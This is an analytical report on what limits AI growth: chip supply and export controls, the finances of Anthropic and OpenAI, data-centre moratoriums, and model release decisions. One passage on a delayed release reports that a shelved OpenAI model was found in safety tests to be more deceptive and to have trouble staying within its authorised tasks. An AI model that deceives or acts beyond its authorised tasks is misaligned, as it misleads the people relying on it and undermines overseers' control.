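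Shortages of Nvidia chips may help improve that software, because companies that cannot get them have to make Ascend work, and Huawei learns what to fix from the problems they encounter. Better chips and software would help those companies build better models, which could require more from the hardware. This feedback loop has only just begun for Huawei, while Nvidia has benefited from a similar one with American AI companies for years.

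### Horinger and Colossus

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

The power of each building was estimated from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and Huawei's chip sales were then used to estimate which chips were inside. The estimate is about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

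Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 cost at most about $43,000 per H100-equivalent, if the whole Memphis campus cost $48.7 billion. China can afford to pay nearly twice as much for some of its computing, but it doesn't have enough chips to build many sites like Horinger. By August 2026 Horinger had used about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips sold, so nine such sites would have used nearly all of them.

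The site will probably grow slowly. Epoch AI projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about three-quarters more than now, while its power capacity more than doubles.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it did not have enough chips to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). By November it was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips in European data centres, which American law still allowed (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

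Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced American chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026), the American agency responsible for export controls, said when it announced the rule that companies should not be able to get round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

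Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of Horinger's capacity. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order between sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

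The rule also requires licences for sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It restricts China's access to fabs as well as to finished chips by making it harder for chip designers without American approval to have advanced chips made abroad.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. If each release brings the same improvement as before, that would at least halve Moonshot's rate of progress. Some overseas access may continue under licence.

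Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This suggests that some Chinese companies depend on American models as well as American chips. Z.AI fears that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Chinese companies are probably the closest test of how much researchers can improve AI when they cannot simply add chips, although their stock of chips has never been completely fixed.

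### Who makes everyone else's chips

American AI companies can buy the best chips, but they depend on most of the same suppliers that China has lost. Memory is scarce for Nvidia too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but Nvidia is reportedly considering cutting the memory in a forthcoming flagship chip from a terabyte to as little as 192 gigabytes. Its memory suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030.

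TSMC committed $165 billion to its Arizona sites in 2025. It aims to start production on a denser process by 2028 and another by 2029. Over the same period, larger packages will let Nvidia put more silicon into each chip, so computing capacity can grow faster than the number of chips. But larger packages need more wafers and memory.

Some AI companies design their own chips but rely on TSMC to make them. In November 2025 Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would probably have to build a gigantic fab. If the fab took as long as TSMC's first Arizona plant, it would start volume production in 2030. The fab would still need ASML's machines, just as xAI's power station needed other companies' turbines.

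A leading AI company could also expand without new fabs by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Increasing the world's supply of AI compute much faster would be harder, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### What AI contributes to chip-making

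AI already helps with small parts of chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, though other researchers disputed whether it did this better than existing software. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip.

AI hardware also helps fabs directly. TSMC has used Nvidia's chips to calculate patterns for lithography, a job that used to take large numbers of ordinary processors. Fabs already move wafers automatically and use machine learning to spot defects. People still maintain the machines and trace unexpected faults, which takes the practical knowledge that Cotra and Lee disagreed about.

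More chip research could bring large gains. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect smaller gains if thinking increases but laboratory capacity does not. Fabs would also need time to manufacture any better designs.

### Could chips hold back an automated economy?

Binder doubts that chipmaking would limit the growth of a robot economy, because chips are a small part of the equipment it needs. Data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output in his fastest-growing mix of industries. If fabs take a long time to build, the economy can order more of them in advance.

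His method puts a price on the wait. Equipment that takes T years to come into use ties up more capital by a factor of

e^(growth rate × T).

At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, an average wait of three years multiplies the share of the economy's capital that fabs must make up by about six. If that share would be 0.5 per cent with no wait, it would have to rise to roughly 3 per cent. This would lower the growth rate only from 0.6 to about 0.585, so a long delay in a small industry slows growth only slightly.

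Some readers of Binder's series think that spending cannot simply make up for the delays in such a complex industry, although they concede that chips might become a bottleneck only after several doublings. Building six times as many fabs requires six times as many lithography machines. The mirrors for EUV machines come from one German company, Zeiss, which would have to expand before ASML could. Binder's calculation assumes that every supplier has already been growing at the right rate, which is not true of today's suppliers.

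Recent growth partly supports the critics. Nvidia's output of chips is rising by about 31 per cent in 2026, a rate that would double it in roughly two and a half years, even though customers want far more than it can supply. Computing capacity is growing much faster because the chips are improving, but Binder's calculation assumes fixed technology, so capacity can grow only by adding chips. Chips are also getting larger, so the 31 per cent figure understates the growth in silicon. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030, which is growth of about 32 per cent a year. Human workers are building all of this, and robots working around the clock might be faster.

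China's experience partly supports Binder's argument. SMIC has shown that a country can make AI chips without EUV machines, so an automated economy that ran short of them could use older machines. Computation on Huawei's chips costs about 3.4 times as much as on Nvidia's, and in Binder's model, growth slows considerably but does not stop even when robots and compute both become ten times as expensive. On the other hand, after years of effort, Huawei still uses foreign memory for roughly two-fifths of its compute. A worldwide automated economy would not have to work around export controls, so it would probably find expansion easier than China has.

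Much depends on how many chips an AI worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, a server with eight H100s replaces about 130 workers, so around 10 million H100s could replace the American workforce of roughly 160 million. Nvidia will make more than twice that much computing power in 2026. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much, which is within the range of plausible estimates, replacing the workforce would take about a billion H100s. Making them would take around ten years at the rate Epoch AI expects Nvidia to reach in 2028, and the economy would then need as many again each time it doubled.

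## How Anthropic and OpenAI pay for computing power

An AI company could grow without investors if each generation of models earned enough to pay for the chips needed for the next. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each covered a little over a third of the company's operating costs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 per cent of these costs and OpenAI's about 43 per cent. Both companies have also promised to buy far more computing power than their current revenue could pay for.

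Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from journalists who have seen its investor documents or spoken to people who know its finances.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the 2025 total, and it then rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about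 $600 million. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expects $35 billion for the year. OpenAI's own estimates have been unreliable. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

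The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026)). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80.

Anthropic's reported losses are misleading too. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains that $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

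Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change mainly to $5 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Short-term compute costs Anthropic much more than capacity it books years ahead. For example, it now rents xAI's first Memphis data centre for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

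OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $13.5 billion including the shares it gives its staff. Excluding those shares, it lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. But it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2027 figure accompanies a forecast that revenue will triple to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

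### How much of the compute bill revenue covers

Compute is the largest cost for both companies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) reports Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure from the company's filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) does the same for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

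| | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 63% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 182% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | about 17 | about 78% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | 35 | about 50 | about 70% |

Anthropic's coverage improved remarkably because demand for Claude exceeded the company's supply of chips. OpenAI's coverage has probably fallen slightly. This estimate is uncertain because the 2026 figures are a forecast and a commitment, and OpenAI's spending has already gone well over plan.

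These percentages make both companies' finances look better than they are, because revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and other expenses. Both companies also need much of their compute just to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used $2.7 billion of compute in 2025 to answer customers' requests and $4.1 billion to train models and do research. After paying for the compute that served customers, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion of revenue left, less than half the cost of the training and research that produce better models.

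A larger problem with using these figures to judge whether the loop pays for itself is that AI companies rent most of their computing power. Their accounts include the rent, but somebody else pays for the chips and buildings in advance. Suppose equipment rents for a quarter of its price each year, and a company increases the equipment it uses from $10 billion to $30 billion. Its annual rent rises from $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion. If its revenue is $8 billion, it can pay the rent, but someone has to find $20 billion for the new equipment. The faster the company grows, the more the price of new equipment exceeds the rent.

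### Where the rest of the money comes from

Share sales have been the largest source of money for computing power. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it raised a record amount by selling shares on the stock market for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, while Dina gives more than $100 billion.

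OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but is now struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has given investors more time to decide. It has put off its stock market listing until 2027. The $20 billion would cover only about six months of the cash OpenAI expects to use next year.

Cloud companies supply a great deal of money indirectly. For years, the large profits that Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn from shopping, advertising and office software paid for most of the data centres, but that has changed as building plans have grown. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in June 2026 that AI investment had come to depend on debt and complicated funding arrangements (Quartz (2026)).

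Much of the debt relies on long leases, which Epoch AI says give banks, insurers and private lending funds the predictable returns they want. Anthropic promises to rent chips or a data centre for many years. Lenders finance the purchase or construction, taking the equipment as collateral, and Anthropic's rent repays them. The lenders still have to judge whether Anthropic will be able to pay. In one such deal, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes from press reports, lenders would provide about $36 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would protect the safest classes of debt against a fall in the chips' value.

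A lease like this replaces a large payment now with many smaller ones later, and these have accumulated. Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says they are spread over the next two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

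About $70 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments is due within twelve months. The company's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, so at that level the payments would take up about all of its revenue. Anthropic is relying on its revenue to keep growing, as it has so far.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), OpenAI has committed $750 billion to computing infrastructure through 2030, about seven times the revenue it forecasts for 2027. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

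### When a supplier invests in its customer

Anthropic and OpenAI get some of the money for computing power from the companies that sell it and the chips. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. Nvidia and its rival AMD have made such deals with AI companies. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion.

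In a hypothetical circular deal, a chip maker pays an AI company $10 billion for new shares, and the AI company spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to produce. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back and reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares of uncertain value.

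If the AI company later earns more than $10 billion from its own customers, the sale was as sound as any other. If it fails, the chip maker loses the $4 billion it spent on production. Other companies could lose more in total, because they may have built fabs and power stations in response to $10 billion of sales that the chip maker had funded itself. Telephone equipment makers suffered similar losses around 2000, when many of the young companies they had lent to went bankrupt.

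Circular deals can also hide how much risk lenders are taking. The Bank for International Settlements said companies often disclose the terms poorly and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders.

Global Finance's *The Circle Game* (2026) says the word "circular" annoys the chief executives involved, and their objection is reasonable. Makers of cars and aircraft have long helped customers pay for what they sell. A supplier may also know more about the customer than an outside investor does. Amazon, for example, can see how much its own cloud customers use Claude. And because the supplier buys shares, the AI company doesn't have to repay the money on a fixed date, so a bad year is less likely to end in default.

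The figures support the defence in Anthropic's case. If Amazon and Google invested every dollar they have promised, they would have put in about $73 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google, so their investments could pay for less than a third of that spending. The rest has to come from customers or from investors that sell nothing to Anthropic. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Some of them are start-ups spending their investors' money, but they also include more than half of the Fortune 500, and most of those companies are not paying with investors' money.

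Supplier investment makes demand for chips look somewhat more self-supporting than it is, but it doesn't account for most of that demand. The demand depends much more on ordinary investors, who have no contractual obligation to keep buying shares.

### Running out of GDP

Investors can't put more money into AI than the world has. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this limit "running out of GDP". If spending starts at 2 per cent of GDP and triples each year, it reaches 6 per cent after one year, 18 after two and 54 after three. A year later it would exceed everything the economy produces.

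Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion. If that share tripled every year, it would reach about 22 per cent after three years. Starting from 0.8 instead of 2 per cent therefore delays the problem by only about ten months. If the United States had to pay for all of this spending, the share of its GDP would be about 3 per cent now and 84 per cent after three years.

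Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI compute has been growing 2.4-fold a year, rather than tripling. At that rate, world spending would reach about 11 per cent of GDP after three years and 28 per cent after four. Investment of every kind, including housing, is only about 18 per cent of American GDP. I doubt spending can grow at this rate for more than about four years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

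After that, computing capacity would still grow, but mainly through better chips. If spending could rise only as fast as the economy, Korinek and McKelvey's figures suggest that capacity would grow by about 25 per cent a year instead of 200 per cent.

If computing power grew more slowly, the effect on AI progress would depend on how far better methods can replace more chips. Tadepalli and METR disagreed about this in the case of Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, assumes that progress in methods depends on growing computing power. On that assumption, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they found that AI might manage month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than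 the past trend implies.

Under the same assumption, a fall in compute growth from 200 to 25 per cent a year would cut the pace of progress to about a fifth. Time horizons, which now double every four to seven months, would take roughly two to three years to double. The assumption rules out a software feedback loop that accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, so it can't be used as evidence against one. The calculation does show how much progress could slow if that loop isn't strong enough by the time funding stops growing.

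### The productivity gain that would keep pace

The limit rises if AI increases GDP. For AI spending to stay at 0.8 per cent of GDP, the world economy would have to grow as fast as that spending, by 140 per cent a year, which nobody expects soon. A more modest requirement is that AI adds at least as much to annual output as the world spends on it.

At 2.4-fold growth, AI spending would be about $14 trillion a year after three years, or 11.5 per cent of today's world GDP. To add that much to world output, AI would have to raise productivity by about 3.7 per cent a year on top of ordinary growth. AI companies would also have to collect that whole gain from their customers. If they collected a third and customers kept the rest, the extra growth would have to be about 10 per cent a year.

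Businesses have reported nothing close to this. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. The same gain across the world economy would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, which would cover today's spending on AI infrastructure but only an eighth of the $14 trillion.

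That survey came out in February, before most of this year's growth in revenue. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Customers presumably think they get more value than they pay for. But even if that value were three times what they pay, it would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of world output, too small to pick out in productivity statistics.

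AI has shown up in the national accounts much more clearly as spending than as extra productivity. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard University, calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American GDP but 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. This measures what companies spent on building AI, whether or not the AI proved useful. The true contribution was smaller, because the United States imported much of the equipment and imports do not add to GDP.

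The weak productivity data are only limited evidence against future gains. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and firms may need time to do the same with AI. But a long delay would be a problem for this feedback loop, because lenders expect to be paid on schedule and AI chips lose value quickly as better ones replace them.

### An advance on real returns, or a bet that could end

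Optimists can treat the borrowing as an advance on revenue that is already coming. A company has to train a model before selling it, so it makes sense to compare this year's compute spending partly with next year's sales. OpenAI's $50 billion of compute for 2026 looks much less reckless beside the $105 billion of revenue expected in 2027. Anthropic has already gone from an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 to roughly breaking even, while multiplying its revenue. If it stopped expanding, it could probably cover its costs from sales, at least until competitors released better models.

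The other reading is that growth depends on investors' expectations, which can change within a week. If OpenAI's revenue doubled in 2027 instead of tripling, and its spending stayed the same, it would need about $75 billion of outside cash instead of $40 billion. It would have to raise the extra money just after missing its forecast, when investors would be less willing to provide it.

Investors appear to have become more careful. Almazora reports that rising borrowing costs have made them wary of data centres built on debt. Anthropic's market value has slipped from $1.5 trillion at its listing to $1.4 trillion, and two OpenAI investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to list below $1.25 trillion. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Cheaper rentals would help Anthropic, which has been overpaying for short-term capacity,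 but would hurt lenders whose loans are secured on chips.

A fall in confidence could spread because the companies depend on one another's promises. If an AI company can't raise money, it may not be able to pay its leases. The lenders would then own chips that other worried owners are also trying to sell, and cloud companies would cancel orders for more. The Bank for International Settlements warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026)).

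I think the first reading fits Anthropic better and the second fits OpenAI better. On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due in the following year, and it has since added the proceeds of its listing. It could survive a bad year or two in the markets, whereas OpenAI would have to cut its spending much sooner.

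Neither company could keep expanding its compute at the present rate without outside funding. Existing data centres, perhaps under new owners, would keep running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. But a company that had been tripling its chips every year could buy only what its revenue covered.

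## American decisions on data centres and model releases

A well-funded AI company still needs a place where it is allowed to build data centres, and it earns nothing from a new model before release. In the United States in 2026, developers abandoned data centres worth tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars after local opposition. OpenAI shelved a leading model because of its own safety tests, and the federal government briefly restricted one of Anthropic's models.

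These decisions slow different feedback loops. Fewer data centres mean less computing power for both research and customers. A delayed release mainly reduces the revenue that pays for more computing power, since the company can still use the model in its own research.

### What local opposition has stopped

The Economist counted at least 20 data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, and valued such cancellations over three years at $85 billion. Fortune (2026) gives a similar number for that quarter, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much larger value of at least $260 billion by early October, about half of it from the third quarter.

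Other counts also disagree. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, but includes projects that opponents only delayed. By the same measure, the second quarter had 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) cites a count of 16 stopped projects. The totals are too uncertain to rely on, but most of the counts show that opponents are stopping more projects than they did last year.

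Heatmap compares its $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest this year. The ratio is almost a third, but it probably overstates the damage because a data centre's cost is spread over several years and developers propose many sites they would never have built anyway. Much of the money is also for chips, which a company can install somewhere else. However, Heatmap's total is probably an undercount, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost.

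Total spending has kept rising so far. In May, Moody's raised its forecast of spending by six of the biggest data centre companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. That was before the summer's cancellations. Heatmap finds that roughly $1 trillion of projects now face serious opposition. About half of the projects that met opposition this year were cancelled. If the same share of the projects now facing opposition were cancelled, developers would lose sites for about $500 billion of investment, which would be much harder to replace.

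A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans, including more than 60 per cent of Republicans, oppose building data centres in their area. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

### Texas stops and starts again

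In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development", but within a year he had ordered a halt to new data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

In June 2026 Abbott told the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its regulator to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they need. The regulator's chair replied in July with a list of what the agencies had already done, and asked the legislature for more authority. On 3 August Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. For the audit, the state asks developers about their owners, tax breaks, electricity and water use, and effects on nearby communities.

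About 300 large data centres faced possible delays under Texas governor Abbott's order to pause approvals, but the order did not cover many others, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the governor's audit of data centres by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). On 21 September, six weeks before he was up for re-election, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

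By 18 November, about eight weeks later, the agency had started reviewing those permits again, and Abbott was the outgoing governor (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). However, a permit does not connect a site to the grid, so a developer affected by both pauses could get the permit and still have to wait for a grid connection.

At Cleanview's estimate of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, a 1 GW data centre that opened eight weeks late would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue. An eight-week permit delay would postpone the opening only if the permit were the last thing the developer was waiting for. A developer still waiting for a transformer might open on the planned date anyway. The larger effect may be on future projects, because developers now know that even a governor who welcomed them can change his mind within months.

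### New York, and whether developers can go next door

New York's pause is longer but affects a smaller market. On 4 June the legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul had said municipalities should decide the issue. On 14 July she signed her own narrower order, the first statewide moratorium in the country.

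For up to a year, Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that draw at least 50 MW. It exempts applications that officials had already accepted as complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). During the pause, the state must study the environmental effects of data centres and write rules for them. New York had four very large data centres in operation and 39 more applications pending (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion.

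Some lawmakers think the order is too weak. Their own bill had still not reached Hochul in early December, six months after it passed, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

At the end of 2025, Virginia had 11,275 MW of data centres in operation, about 17 times the 657 MW in the New York and New Jersey market. A developer refused in New York could therefore look to Virginia instead. Binder expects the same to happen with robots. If one state regulates them away, he writes, "the build-out moves next door" and the more permissive states collect the profits.

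In 2026, people living near data centre sites often objected too. Loudoun County, which has Virginia's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In most states, at least one city or county had already moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Even Memphis, where xAI built quickly, now has a temporary moratorium. Developers have still found places to build, partly because few states have adopted moratoriums. Maine's legislature approved one in April, before New York's, but the governor vetoed it.

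### What a late release costs

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

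A better model attracts customers and lets an AI company charge more. When a release is delayed, the company earns less but still has to pay for computing power it has promised to buy. It must then raise more from investors or buy less computing power than planned for its next model.

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion, which is equivalent to growth of nearly 10 per cent a month. If delays pushed all of that growth back by one month, its 2027 revenue would be about $9 billion lower, a shortfall equal to almost a quarter of the $40 billion of cash it already expects to use that year.

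A single late release should cost much less than this. Customers keep paying for the older model, and a stronger successor can recover some of the lost revenue. Releasing a bad model can be expensive too, because businesses may stop trusting a company whose agents deceive them.

OpenAI could also have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in its research, although a model that strays beyond its authorised tasks is a risk there as well. A delay like this weakens the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but has much less effect on the core loop inside the company. If that loop became strong enough to sustain acceleration, keeping models off the market would not stop it.

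Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 was different because the government intervened. The company released the model on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker one. Within days the government placed Fable 5 under export controls, which Binder attributes to the strong hacking abilities of the latest models. An export control requires a licence to supply something to foreign customers, so it can cut off part of a company's market without banning the product at home. The controls were temporary, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 per cent in the following quarter, though it might have risen further without the interruption.

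### Powers that exist and powers in draft

American officials have much stronger powers over data centres than over models. A county board can refuse a building that would hold 100,000 chips, but no federal agency has to approve a model before its developer sells it to Americans. The table lists the main powers as of early December 2026.

| Power | Status |
|---|---|
| Refuse planning permission for a data centre | Cities and counties have it |
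| Pause environmental permits or grid connections | States have it; New York and Texas have used it |
| Restrict exports of a model | The federal government has it and used it on Claude Fable 5 |
| Hold back a model that fails safety tests | Companies decide for themselves |
| Block a dangerous model | Proposed in all three bills before Congress |
| Require approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed in the MONITOR Act |
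| Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Proposed in the SAFE AI Act |
| Limit how fast AI capabilities grow | Proposed in the SAFE AI Act |

Federal and state governments also have some weaker powers over models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states can sue companies after their products cause harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to seek approval.

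*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before models are released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people.

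The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could directly slow the research loop, since it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow as well as which models reach customers. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow 6- to 23-fold in that time. The export control on Claude Fable 5 took days because the government used a power it already had.

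### What growth needs from institutions

Moratoriums and release rules slow growth. Growth through markets also depends on courts, contracts and insurance, and would be slower or in some cases impossible without them. Because both the restrictions and the supports come from institutions, government's role in supporting AI growth is easy to overlook.

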